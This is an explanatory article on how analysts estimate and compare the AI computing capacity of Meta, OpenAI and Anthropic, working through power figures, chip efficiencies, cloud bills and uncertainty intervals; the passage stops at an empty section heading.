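# Estimating and projecting the AI compute of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

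## What counts as a lab's compute

In the AI industry, compute means computing capacity and, in practice, the specialised chips that supply it. These are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres (the TPU and Trainium). Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably among the five developers with the most compute, along with Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI is the research organisation that makes most of the public estimates in this field.

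None of the three companies publishes a full count of its chips. Outsiders estimate the totals from electricity figures, cloud bills, chip sales and satellite images, and their estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Meta owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented. Meta's AI lab probably still had less compute available than OpenAI did, because much of Meta's fleet does other work.

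### What the chips do

A lab divides its chips between research, training and inference. In training, a model learns from data. Inference means running the finished model for users, as when someone asks ChatGPT or Claude a question. Research uses a lot of compute because a lab runs experiments at many scales before the final training run, which produces a named model. That final run accounts for less than half of the lab's spending on research and development compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

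A lab can move the same chips from one job to another. Anthropic's stock market prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). By that article's calculation, serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). So two labs with the same total compute could have quite different amounts available for building their next models.

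People compare the totals anyway, because more compute for training and research has been a main reason models have become more capable, and because a shortage of compute limits sales. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), pointed out in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year since 2023, and argued that more compute would have brought in more customers. OpenAI has an interest in making that argument while it raises money for chips, and the causation also runs the other way, since revenue pays for compute. But Anthropic's prospectus also reports more customer demand than its available compute can meet.

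### Who owns and who rents

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Three years before Friar wrote, OpenAI relied on one supplier. By 2026 it rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a cloud company that specialises in AI), and it had also signed with Google and Amazon. Friar calls this policy "partnering rather than owning". Nearly all of OpenAI's chips in 2025 came from Nvidia.

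Anthropic rents its compute mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. SpaceX rents it all of Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, and part of another. Anthropic's prospectus lists further contracts with Microsoft and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Its fleet mixes Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, with AMD chips due in 2027, which makes it harder to convert electricity figures into chip counts for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic may not keep renting all its chips. It has started a programme called "Anthropic Direct" to procure chips itself and install them in rented buildings, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

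Meta is one of five very large data centre operators, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, that together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Meta owned about a tenth of the world total. The other four rent much of their capacity to customers, but Meta has had no cloud division and keeps its chips for two internal users. These are Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which develops its frontier AI models, and the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. The recommender systems are also large neural networks, and they earn Meta a great deal of money. Meta does not disclose how it divides its chips between the two, but outside guesses are around half each. Since the second half of 2025, Meta has also signed contracts to rent capacity from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, so MSL can use chips that Meta does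 not own.

### One invented fleet, five numbers

Suppose a parent company has bought 100,000 chips by 31 December. 60,000 are Nvidia H100s, a 2022 GPU that the industry uses as a standard for comparing compute, and 40,000 are a newer model that does 2.5 times as many operations per second. Half of the newer chips arrived in December and are still in their crates. The parent gives half of its running capacity to its AI lab and half to its recommender systems. The lab also rents 10,000 H100s from a cloud company.

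Old and new chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) before adding them up. A chip's H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second (FLOP/s) divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that suits AI work. Each newer chip in the example counts as 2.5 H100e.

| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owned compute | 60,000 + 40,000 × 2.5 | 160,000 H100e |
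| Operational compute (own chips) | 60,000 + 20,000 × 2.5 | 110,000 H100e |
| Compute allocated to the lab | half of 110,000, plus 10,000 rented | 65,000 H100e |
| IT power of the running chips | 60,000 × 1.5 kW + 20,000 × 2 kW | 130 MW |
| Facility power | 130 MW × 1.3 | 169 MW |

Owned compute covers every chip the company has bought, including those still in crates. In practice, the count includes chips even before they reach the data centre. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that its figures rest mainly on chip sellers' revenue, and that sellers record a sale when they hand hardware to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The 10,000 rented chips appear in the cloud company's total, not the parent's. Joint ventures make ownership less clear, as with Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building and outside investors will partly own.

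Operational compute includes only chips that are installed, powered and ready for work. The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its readiness. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters in its models. Even a short lag matters a lot when a fleet is growing quickly, because the latest purchases are both numerous and powerful. In the example, a fifth of the chips are in crates, but they account for 31% of the capacity.

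Contracted capacity exceeds available capacity by even more. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts (GW) in the United States. It had about 1.9 GW available at the end of 2025.

Allocated compute is the part of operational compute that a given lab may use, whoever owns it. This measure makes Meta's lab comparable with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is what Epoch AI means by compute "used", even though it includes chips that the lab could use but leaves idle.

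A power figure may refer to IT power, facility power or the rated power of the chips alone. IT power is the most electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is 1.3 in the example. Epoch AI allows for values from 1.1 to 1.7. Mistaking the example's 169 MW for IT power would give an estimate of 143,000 running H100e, which is 30% too high. The rated power of the chips alone is roughly half of what the whole site draws.

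The H100e is also limited because it is based on chips' specified arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, which can matter as much as arithmetic for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index, released in November 2026, that includes both when comparing chips on inference. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues at the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (2026) that Trainium gives especially good value where memory speed is the bottleneck. If so, a count in H100e may understate the compute of Anthropic, which uses more Trainium than any other customer outside Amazon.

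No chip reaches its peak FLOP/s in real work. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak FLOP/s that a training run turns into useful arithmetic. At an MFU of 40%, the invented lab's 65,000 H100e would do as much useful arithmetic as 26,000 H100s running at their peak.

### A day and a year

All the numbers in the table measure a stock, the fleet on a single day. A compute bill and the total arithmetic a lab performs in a year are both flows, measured over a period. The distinction would hardly matter if the fleet stayed the same size.

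But suppose the invented lab began January with 16,250 H100e and grew at a constant rate to 65,000 by the end of December. OpenAI achieved about the same fourfold rise in 2025. The lab's average over the year was about 35,000 H100e, or 54% of the final figure. A fleet that multiplies by *g* over the year at a constant growth rate has an average size of (*g* − 1)/(*g* ln *g*) times its size on the last day, which is 72% for a doubling and 61% for a tripling. A rival with a constant 40,000 H100e would have had more compute to use over the year, despite having a much smaller fleet on 31 December.

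The same applies to spending. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Josh You of Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is a run rate of close to $40 billion a year. A comparison of one lab's annual total with another's run rate can therefore be off by a large factor, even if both figures are quoted correctly.

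### Models served through other companies' clouds

Even allocated compute can be hard to assign to one company. Many businesses use Claude or OpenAI's models through a cloud company, which runs the requests on its own chips and bills the customer. That compute could be counted as the lab's or the cloud company's.

The accounts give different answers for the two labs. When a customer buys Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, Anthropic is the legal seller. It books the full price as revenue and pays Amazon a fee for the infrastructure plus a share of the sale, as Ontiveros and colleagues describe. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft worked the other way round. Microsoft ran the models at its own expense, and OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of that revenue at all. (Its newer deal with Amazon resembles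 Anthropic's, so OpenAI now has both kinds.)

One can argue for counting these chips because they earn the lab money, as its own inference fleet does. But the lab earns less from them and may be unable to switch them to research. Epoch AI follows the accounts, so it counts this compute for Anthropic and tries to leave it out for OpenAI. It thinks the choice changes the estimates by around 10 to 25%. In the invented case, if a cloud company used 10,000 H100e of its own to serve the lab's models, counting them would raise the lab's total from 65,000 to 75,000, or by 15%.

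The estimate for Anthropic in 2025 is based on the $360 million the lab reportedly paid its cloud partners as their share of sales. If they kept 20 to 40% of each sale, customers spent very roughly $1 billion on Claude through the clouds, perhaps a quarter of Anthropic's inference revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training that year, so the compute used to serve Claude through the clouds was about a tenth of its total. For OpenAI, including this kind of compute might add as much as 25% to the total. Epoch AI had earlier put the upper limit at 50%.

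This unequal treatment flatters Anthropic. Put the cloud-served chips into both totals, or take them out of both, and OpenAI's lead widens.

Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, Hindustan Times reports. The disputed share of its compute probably hasn't doubled along with that share of revenue. If serving customers took at most 27% of the compute bill, serving those who bought through the clouds took at most about 13%, assuming that a dollar of sales costs the same to serve by either route.

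### Who does the estimating

In September 2026, Epoch AI launched public estimates of the compute each lab uses, and anyone can inspect them, including the code, for free. Epoch bases the estimates on company statements, financial filings, press reports, satellite images of data centres and what commercial analysts choose to release.

SemiAnalysis is the best known of those analysts. It sells a model that breaks down data centre capacity by end user and quarter. A comparison of labs needs this breakdown, but most of it is available only to subscribers, and the public sees a few charts and figures. Epoch AI uses some of those figures as inputs, notably for Meta, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than if their estimates were independent.

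Labs know how much compute they have, but they disclose it selectively. OpenAI has published its capacity in gigawatts. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that an OpenAI memo to investors in April 2026 put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. The public estimate of Anthropic's compute relies heavily on that figure, but there is reason for caution because OpenAI wrote the memo to show that it was ahead and widening its lead. Anthropic's prospectus gives the dollar value of its contracts but not their capacity in gigawatts or a breakdown by chip type.

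Independent analysts who post on internet forums also make estimates, without private data. For example, they divide a reported cloud bill by a rental price, or ask whether one famous campus can be most of a lab's compute. They are often quick to notice when two published numbers are inconsistent.

Most inputs to these estimates are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo models. For example, an outsider who cannot see the invented company's books might estimate that it has between 90,000 and 134,000 H100e of chips running, most likely about 110,000, and that the lab's share is between 35 and 71%, most likely about half. A computer draws a random value from each range, with values near the middle more likely, multiplies the two, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median, or middle result, is 55,000 H100e. The 90% interval, which excludes the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results,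 is about 37,000 to 82,000. This is narrower than the range of 31,500 to 95,000 found by multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends, because both inputs are seldom at the same extreme at once.

Such an interval reflects the estimator's beliefs, and it is only as good as the ranges used to calculate it, some of which are guesses. Two companies' intervals can also overlap even when there is little doubt which company has more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that both buy from Nvidia. Part of the uncertainty about each company comes from not knowing how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise both estimates together.

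## From gigawatts to chips: OpenAI and Anthropic

The main public estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic start from two power figures, the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed for itself and the 1.4 GW that it attributed to Anthropic. A gigawatt can run a limited number of chips of a given type, and manufacturers publish each type's speed. An analyst who knows how much power a lab has and which chips it runs can therefore calculate its capacity in H100e.

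### How many H100e fit in a megawatt

The calculation is a weighted sum over the types of chip in the fleet:

H100e = IT power × Σ (share of chip type × H100e per megawatt of that type)

The Σ means that the bracket is worked out for each type of chip and the results are added up. The shares are fractions of the fleet's total power, not of its number of chips. If a fleet has equal numbers of 1,500 W and 1,000 W chips, the 1,500 W chips have a 60% share.

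An installed chip needs much more power than its own rating. In Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that went on sale around the end of 2024, the GPU alone is rated at about 1,200 W. Ordinary processors, memory and networking in the server bring the total to 1,833 W per GPU. Switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14%, for a total of 2,090 W of IT power. One megawatt of IT power therefore runs about 478 of these GPUs. Each does 2.53 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so one megawatt provides about 1,210 H100e.

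An H100 server needs 1,275 W per GPU. The extra 14% raises that to 1,453 W, so a megawatt runs 688 H100s. The table adds two other chips that matter for these labs. The power figures come from Epoch AI, and the speed of the A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, comes from Nvidia's specification.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | 340 |
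| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |

Some of these inputs are more certain than others. Epoch AI takes the 14% from Nvidia's reference design for a GB200 cluster and, according to the *Methodology* for its data centre database, applies it to every type of chip. Amazon has not published the power needs of its Trainium2 servers, so the 871 W is an estimate from Epoch's study of Amazon's data centres.

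Misreading Nvidia's labels can also make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Its data sheets usually list speeds "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the listed speed by skipping some of the arithmetic. The H100's sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second, which Epoch AI halves because most frontier training runs don't use sparsity. The name GB200 can cause the same size of error. Strictly, it refers to a module with two GPUs, but people in the industry who talk about 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The table's figures of 2,090 W and 2.53 H100e are per GPU.

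All the wattages are maximums, as is a data centre's stated capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Using a lab's average electricity use in the formula would therefore undercount its chips.

The efficiencies explain why a gigawatt added in 2026 usually provides more compute than one added in 2023. A gigawatt of H100s provides 688,000 H100e, and a gigawatt of GB200s provides 1.21 million. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 averaged only about 515 H100e per megawatt, as expected if A100s and H100s each used about half the power. A megawatt of GB200s provides 2.3 times as much. The gain depends on the chip, however, and a lab that fills a new building with Trainium2 in 2026 gets only about 10% more compute per megawatt than it would have got from H100s.

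### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

Friar put OpenAI's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. She didn't say whether these were averages or year-end values, but an OpenAI chart that Epoch AI reproduces labels them "ending GW", so they are year-end values. The chart also marks the 2025 value as an estimate, so OpenAI evidently made that estimate before the year ended.

OpenAI has not published which chips use this power. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, excluding chips made for the Chinese market and allowing for the deployment lag. This is reasonable for 2025, when nearly all of OpenAI's chips came from Nvidia. OpenAI had signed deals for AMD chips, Trainium and a custom Broadcom chip, but Epoch assumes that none of these had reached a significant scale. OpenAI also mostly rents on long contracts, often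 for around five years, so it keeps old chips in its fleet as it adds new ones.

By the end of 2025 this method gives OpenAI roughly three Hopper GPUs (the H100 and its sibling, the H200) for every two Blackwells, plus some remaining A100s. Leaving the A100s aside, each generation uses about half the power, and the blend comes to about 945 H100e per megawatt:

0.51 × 688 + 0.49 × 1,210 ≈ 945

Multiplying by 1,900 MW gives 1.80 million H100e. Accounting for the old A100s and adjusting for uncertain inputs lowers this to Epoch's median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Blackwells are a minority of the chips but supply more than 60% of the capacity.

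Here are Epoch AI's medians for all three years. The last column divides the H100e that OpenAI gained each year by the power it gained that year.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute | H100e per MW added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 (whole fleet) |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 710 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 1,040 |

Power rose 9.5-fold over the two years and compute about 17-fold. (The 710 for 2024 is a little above the value for a pure H100 fleet, mainly because the model leans towards OpenAI having slightly more power than it disclosed.)

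OpenAI's mix of chips may differ from that of Nvidia's average customer. A large and favoured buyer could get new chips earlier than others, or it could have to take what its cloud partners had already ordered. But the possible error is limited, because OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have come to about 1.3 million H100e if everything it added that year had been Hopper, and about 2.0 million if everything had been GB200s. If it got Blackwells somewhat earlier than average, the total would be perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 million.

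The deployment lag affects this estimate only through the chip mix, because OpenAI disclosed the power it had, and the estimate doesn't require guessing how many of its chips were not yet installed. Blackwell sales were rising quickly during 2025, so the longer the lag, the more of OpenAI's new capacity must have been Hoppers sold in earlier quarters. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025, even after the cloud companies had received the servers, which supports assuming a longer lag for that part of the year.

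### Whether 1.9 gigawatts is IT power

The biggest uncertainty is that Friar did not specify whether the 1.9 GW was IT power or facility power. If it was facility power, OpenAI had fewer chips than calculated above.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the gigawatts refer to IT power and a 10% chance that they refer to facility power. It favors IT power because people in the technology industry quote it more often, and because the facility reading would leave OpenAI with "just over 1 million" H100e, which Epoch finds surprisingly low.

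The low figure assumes rather inefficient buildings. The 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database have a total of 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 GW by 1.3 leaves 1.46 GW for the chips, or about 1.3 million H100e. A figure of just over 1 million requires a ratio close to 1.7, the top of Epoch's range. Reading the 1.9 GW as facility power is therefore less strange than Epoch suggests. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill is better evidence against that reading. It gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the IT reading, though with wide error bars.

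Another piece of evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Before the end of 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to finish the year with about 2.4 GW of capacity running on Nvidia chips. That is 1.26 times what OpenAI later disclosed, which is about the usual ratio of facility power to IT power. Both numbers could therefore describe the same data centres, with the plan in facility power and the disclosure in IT power. But construction delays are common and would explain the gap equally well.

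How much this matters depends on how likely each reading is. Someone who thought the two equally likely should expect about 1.5 million H100e for OpenAI instead of 1.74 million. At Epoch's odds, the facility reading hardly changes the median but lowers the bottom of the interval. The model's IT power for the end of 2025 has a median of 1,950 MW and a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW, which extends further below the median than above it.

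Each of the remaining inputs has a smaller effect on the estimate. Epoch AI allows for error in OpenAI's internal total, putting the true figure between 0.9 and 1.2 times the disclosed one. It also lets the extra power for switches and other equipment outside the servers vary from almost nothing to 35%. The estimate falls by 16% at 35%, because each chip needs more power and fewer chips fit, and rises by 14% at the low end.

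Rounding makes OpenAI's tripling in 2024 much less certain than its tripling in 2025. The disclosed figures appear to be rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by up to 0.05 GW. That is less than 3% of the 1.9 GW disclosed for 2025, but a quarter of the 0.2 GW disclosed for the end of 2023. If OpenAI's true capacity was between 0.15 and 0.25 GW at the end of 2023 and between 0.55 and 0.65 GW a year later, it could have grown anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold in 2024. Epoch measured the bars on OpenAI's chart to try to recover more precise figures, but their heights matched the rounded labels.

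### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

Applying the same formula to Anthropic requires more guesswork about both the power and the chips. The calculation starts from 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI models as IT power with a median of 1,377 MW and a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Epoch next divides the power among three makers' chips. It estimates Trainium2's share at about half (median 52%, interval 35 to 70%), based mainly on the size of Project Rainier, a very large group of Trainium2 data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It treats the rest of the fleet as one block. For the Nvidia chips in that block, it assumes OpenAI's mix of Hoppers and Blackwells, which gives 945 H100e per megawatt. For the TPUs, it uses the average of Google's recent generations, 1,009 H100e per megawatt. These figures are so close that Anthropic's unknown split between Nvidia and Google chips hardly affects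 the estimate, and Epoch uses the midpoint, 977.

The whole estimate then fits on one line:

1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. On these figures, Anthropic had 74% as much power as OpenAI but only 68% as many H100e, because half of its power went to a chip that does less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than a Blackwell.

The estimate for Anthropic depends far more on the power figure than on the guess about Trainium2's share of that power. When Epoch assumed that 20% of the power went to Trainium2, the median was 1.30 million H100e, and at 80% it was 1.11 million. This fourfold increase in the share lowers the median by only 15% because Trainium2 is only about 23% less efficient than the rest of the fleet. At 1.0 GW, Anthropic would have had about 0.87 million H100e, and at 1.9 GW about 1.64 million.

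In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips, which provides a check on the share. At 871 W each, a million chips need 0.87 GW. Epoch's central case implies about 820,000 chips at the end of December, so the fleet would have had to grow by at least 180,000 in under four months. That is plausible, because Amazon was adding Trainium2 capacity for Anthropic during the first half of the year.

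The announcement does suggest that Epoch's estimate of Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power may be slightly low. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch calculates that Anthropic would have been using about 58% of that capacity if half of its 1.4 GW was Trainium2. A million chips would be closer to 70%. But even if all million were already running in December, they would have taken 62% of Anthropic's power, and the estimate of its total compute would fall by less than 3%.

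The chips in the announcement also come to about 660,000 H100e, before counting any of Anthropic's TPUs or Nvidia GPUs. This number is useful because it comes from Anthropic and doesn't rely on anything from OpenAI. It makes a total of around a million H100e by the spring of 2026 easy to believe, but it isn't enough to tell whether the fleet at the end of December was 1.0 million or 1.4 million.

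### A rival's estimate

The 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo OpenAI sent to investors in April 2026. Kim, who reviewed the memo, gives the fullest account of it in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In the memo, which had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", OpenAI compared its own growth from 0.2 to 1.9 GW with its estimate of 1.4 GW for Anthropic in 2025. It also forecast that Anthropic would have much less compute than OpenAI itself planned to have, and told investors that a shortage of compute was now limiting what AI companies could sell.

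OpenAI's interest in showing a large gap was partly commercial. Both companies were moving towards stock market listings, as Quartz reported, and Anthropic had been taking business customers from OpenAI. A low figure for Anthropic also helped OpenAI's side of a public dispute over compute spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that some competitors were taking reckless risks with theirs, and OpenAI replied in the memo that Anthropic's caution looked in hindsight like a failure to foresee demand.

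Neither Kim nor Quartz reports how OpenAI arrived at 1.4 GW. OpenAI may know a lot about Anthropic's compute, since the two labs work with some of the same cloud companies and chip suppliers and can buy the same analysts' research. But its estimate could be off by a few hundred megawatts without anyone outside Anthropic noticing.

Epoch's range does not lean upwards, even though any bias in OpenAI's figure probably makes it too low. In proportional terms, 1.0 GW is about as far below Epoch's median as 1.9 GW is above it. This is partly because the figure could also be too high. If OpenAI was estimating Anthropic's facility power, the IT power would be lower, and dividing 1.4 GW by 1.4 gives 1.0 GW, the bottom of the range. An upward correction for OpenAI's motives and a downward one for the definition could roughly cancel, but nobody knows the right size of either.

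OpenAI probably used the same definition for both companies, since it put the figures side by side. If so, a mistake about IT power would lower both estimates. At a ratio of 1.3, OpenAI would fall to about 1.3 million H100e and Anthropic to about 0.9 million, leaving OpenAI's proportional lead about the same. This error would therefore affect the comparison between the labs less than it would affect either estimate. The comparison could still be wrong if OpenAI misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

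Anthropic neither confirmed nor disputed the estimate. When Bloomberg and CNBC asked for comment, it referred them to remarks by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 GW of capacity starting in 2027. Rao had called this "our most significant compute commitment to date". Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, quotes another phrase from the reply, "our disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". The reply defended Anthropic's strategy but did not address how much compute it had in 2025. A company with far more than 1.4 GW would have had some reason to correct the figure for future investors, but it might also have preferred to keep a competitor guessing, so the silence is weak evidence. Anthropic's prospectus did not settle the matter six months later either.

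Other outside figures are scarce. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic started 2026 with about 2 GW, which at Epoch's blended efficiency would be 1.73 million H100e, level with OpenAI. But 22V built its series from announced deals and warns that the timing may be imprecise, and announced capacity often arrives late. If its 2 GW is facility power, the IT power would be about 1.5 GW, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. The figure is little more than a reason to take the upper half of Epoch's range seriously.

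Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only about 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even wider gap. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's fleet having three-quarters of the power of OpenAI's, unless Anthropic paid less for its chips or got much of its capacity late in the year.

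## From cloud bills to chips

A lab that rents its chips in effect pays for them by the hour. Anyone who knows the lab's bill and the hourly price can therefore work out the size of its fleet without knowing anything about its power supply:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

An H100e-hour is one hour's use of capacity equal to one H100. At $2 an hour, one H100e costs $17,520 for the 8,760 hours in a year, so a lab that spends $1 billion a year has about 57,000 of them.

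Neither input is easy to find. Reporters and company accounts give spending for a whole year or quarter, but the formula uses the rate on a particular day. Contract prices are mostly confidential, and by 2026 one buyer could be paying three times as much as another for the same amount of computing.

### Anthropic at the end of 2024

Nobody has published a power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimates its compute from cloud spending. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Its annualized spending rate on 31 December 2024 was probably between those totals, because the 2024 total includes the small fleet of early that year and the 2025 total includes chips that arrived late in 2025.

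The exact rate depends on how spending grew. If it grew steadily through both years, it multiplied by 2.72 (6.8 ÷ 2.5) every twelve months. The rate at the turn of the year was then

2025 total × *g* ÷ (e^*g* − 1)

where *g* is the natural logarithm of the growth factor during 2025, in this case almost exactly 1. The result is 6.8 × 1 ÷ 1.72, or about $4.0 billion a year.

Epoch thinks spending probably grew faster than this during 2025, so it multiplies *g* by a "growth shape" factor with a median of 1.16 and a 90% interval of 0.9 to 1.5. If spending grew faster during the year, it must have started lower to reach the same total. The formula gives $4.2 billion a year with a factor of 0.9, $3.6 billion with 1.16, and $2.9 billion with 1.5.

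For the price, Epoch starts from one-year H100 rentals, which fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, since it signs for several years at a time and uses cheaper TPUs and Trainium chips. On the other hand, a compute bill may include costs other than chip time, which would raise the effective price. Epoch's median is $1.95, with an interval of $1.50 to $2.50. The calculation is then

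$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The price alone could move the estimate from 163,000 (at $2.50) to 272,000 (at $1.50). The growth shape matters a little less and could move it from about 172,000 to 245,000.

Anthropic's prospectus, released in October 2026 after Epoch published this model, helps to settle how quickly the company's compute spending grew at different times. Anthropic spent 251% of its $376 million revenue on compute in the first quarter of 2025, according to Hindustan Times. That is $944 million, or an annual rate of $3.8 billion as of about mid-February. Spending then rose by almost half in the next quarter. If it was rising as fast over the winter, the annual rate on 31 December 2024 was about $3.1 billion, enough for some 180,000 H100e. Steady growth would have put the December rate at $4.0 billion, higher than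 the rate six weeks later. Epoch was right to assume that spending climbed more steeply in 2025, though the climb may have been even steeper than it assumed.

### OpenAI counted both ways

OpenAI is the one lab for which both a bill and a disclosed power figure exist for two year-ends. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI compares the results:

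| Date | From spending (90% interval) | From power (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million H100e (1.24–2.17 million) |

(The 384,000 differs slightly from the 386,000 given earlier, most likely because each run of the model draws new random values.)

The medians for the end of 2025 are only 6% apart, but this is partly luck, because the price is so uncertain. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, its bill was running at about $24.5 billion a year by the end of December, so 1.64 million H100e implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e an hour. SemiAnalysis found lower prices in its August 2025 survey of three-year rentals. An H100 cost $1.30 an hour and a GB200 cost $3.30, which is also $1.30 per H100e. The H200 and the newer GB300 cost about $1.60 per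 H100e. At those prices, OpenAI could have rented between 1.7 and 2.1 million H100e for the same amount.

If OpenAI's 1.9 GW was facility power, and it had only about 1.3 million H100e, it was paying around $2.15 an hour for each. That price is high for 2025 but believable for H100s rented on contracts from 2023 or 2024, so the bill does not rule out that the 1.9 GW was facility power.

The gap is much wider for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate is about a third higher. The assumption of steady growth could explain the whole gap. Under that assumption, OpenAI was spending at a rate of $10.2 billion a year on 31 December 2024. If its spending instead grew during 2025 as fast as the top of Epoch's range for Anthropic, the rate was only $7.9 billion, which gives about 390,000 H100e at the same hourly price. Such fast growth is plausible because OpenAI's power more than tripled in 2025,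 while its annual spending rose only 2.4-fold.

The rental price could also explain the gap on its own. $10.2 billion a year would pay for just 384,000 H100e if OpenAI was paying about $3 an hour for each, roughly what an H100 cost in 2023. A company that rents on long contracts may well still have been paying 2023 prices at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's earlier work on OpenAI's 2024 spending allowed for $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, a range wide enough to double or halve an estimate. Rounding in the disclosed 0.6 GW explains at most 8%.

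Epoch relies on the power method for both years. That seems right, since OpenAI stated its power for the day in question, while the spending method requires guessing both a rate and a price.

### Anthropic's small bill for 2025

The two methods' results differ more for Anthropic, which spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025 but had about 75% as much power. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations without choosing among them. Some of them can be tested using the prospectus.

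The prospectus confirms that the leaked spending figure was roughly right. The $6.8 billion came from reporting in December 2025, when Anthropic's results for the year were still projections, as Epoch AI notes. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion, which is 8% more and within the 20% error Epoch had allowed for in either direction. With the new figure, Anthropic's spending rises from 42% to 45% of OpenAI's.

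OpenAI's $16.3 billion is harder to check. Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, or nearly $17 billion, went to Microsoft. Some of that may have paid for things other than compute, and OpenAI also rented from other clouds, so the accounts show only that $16.3 billion is about the right size.

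#### Late growth

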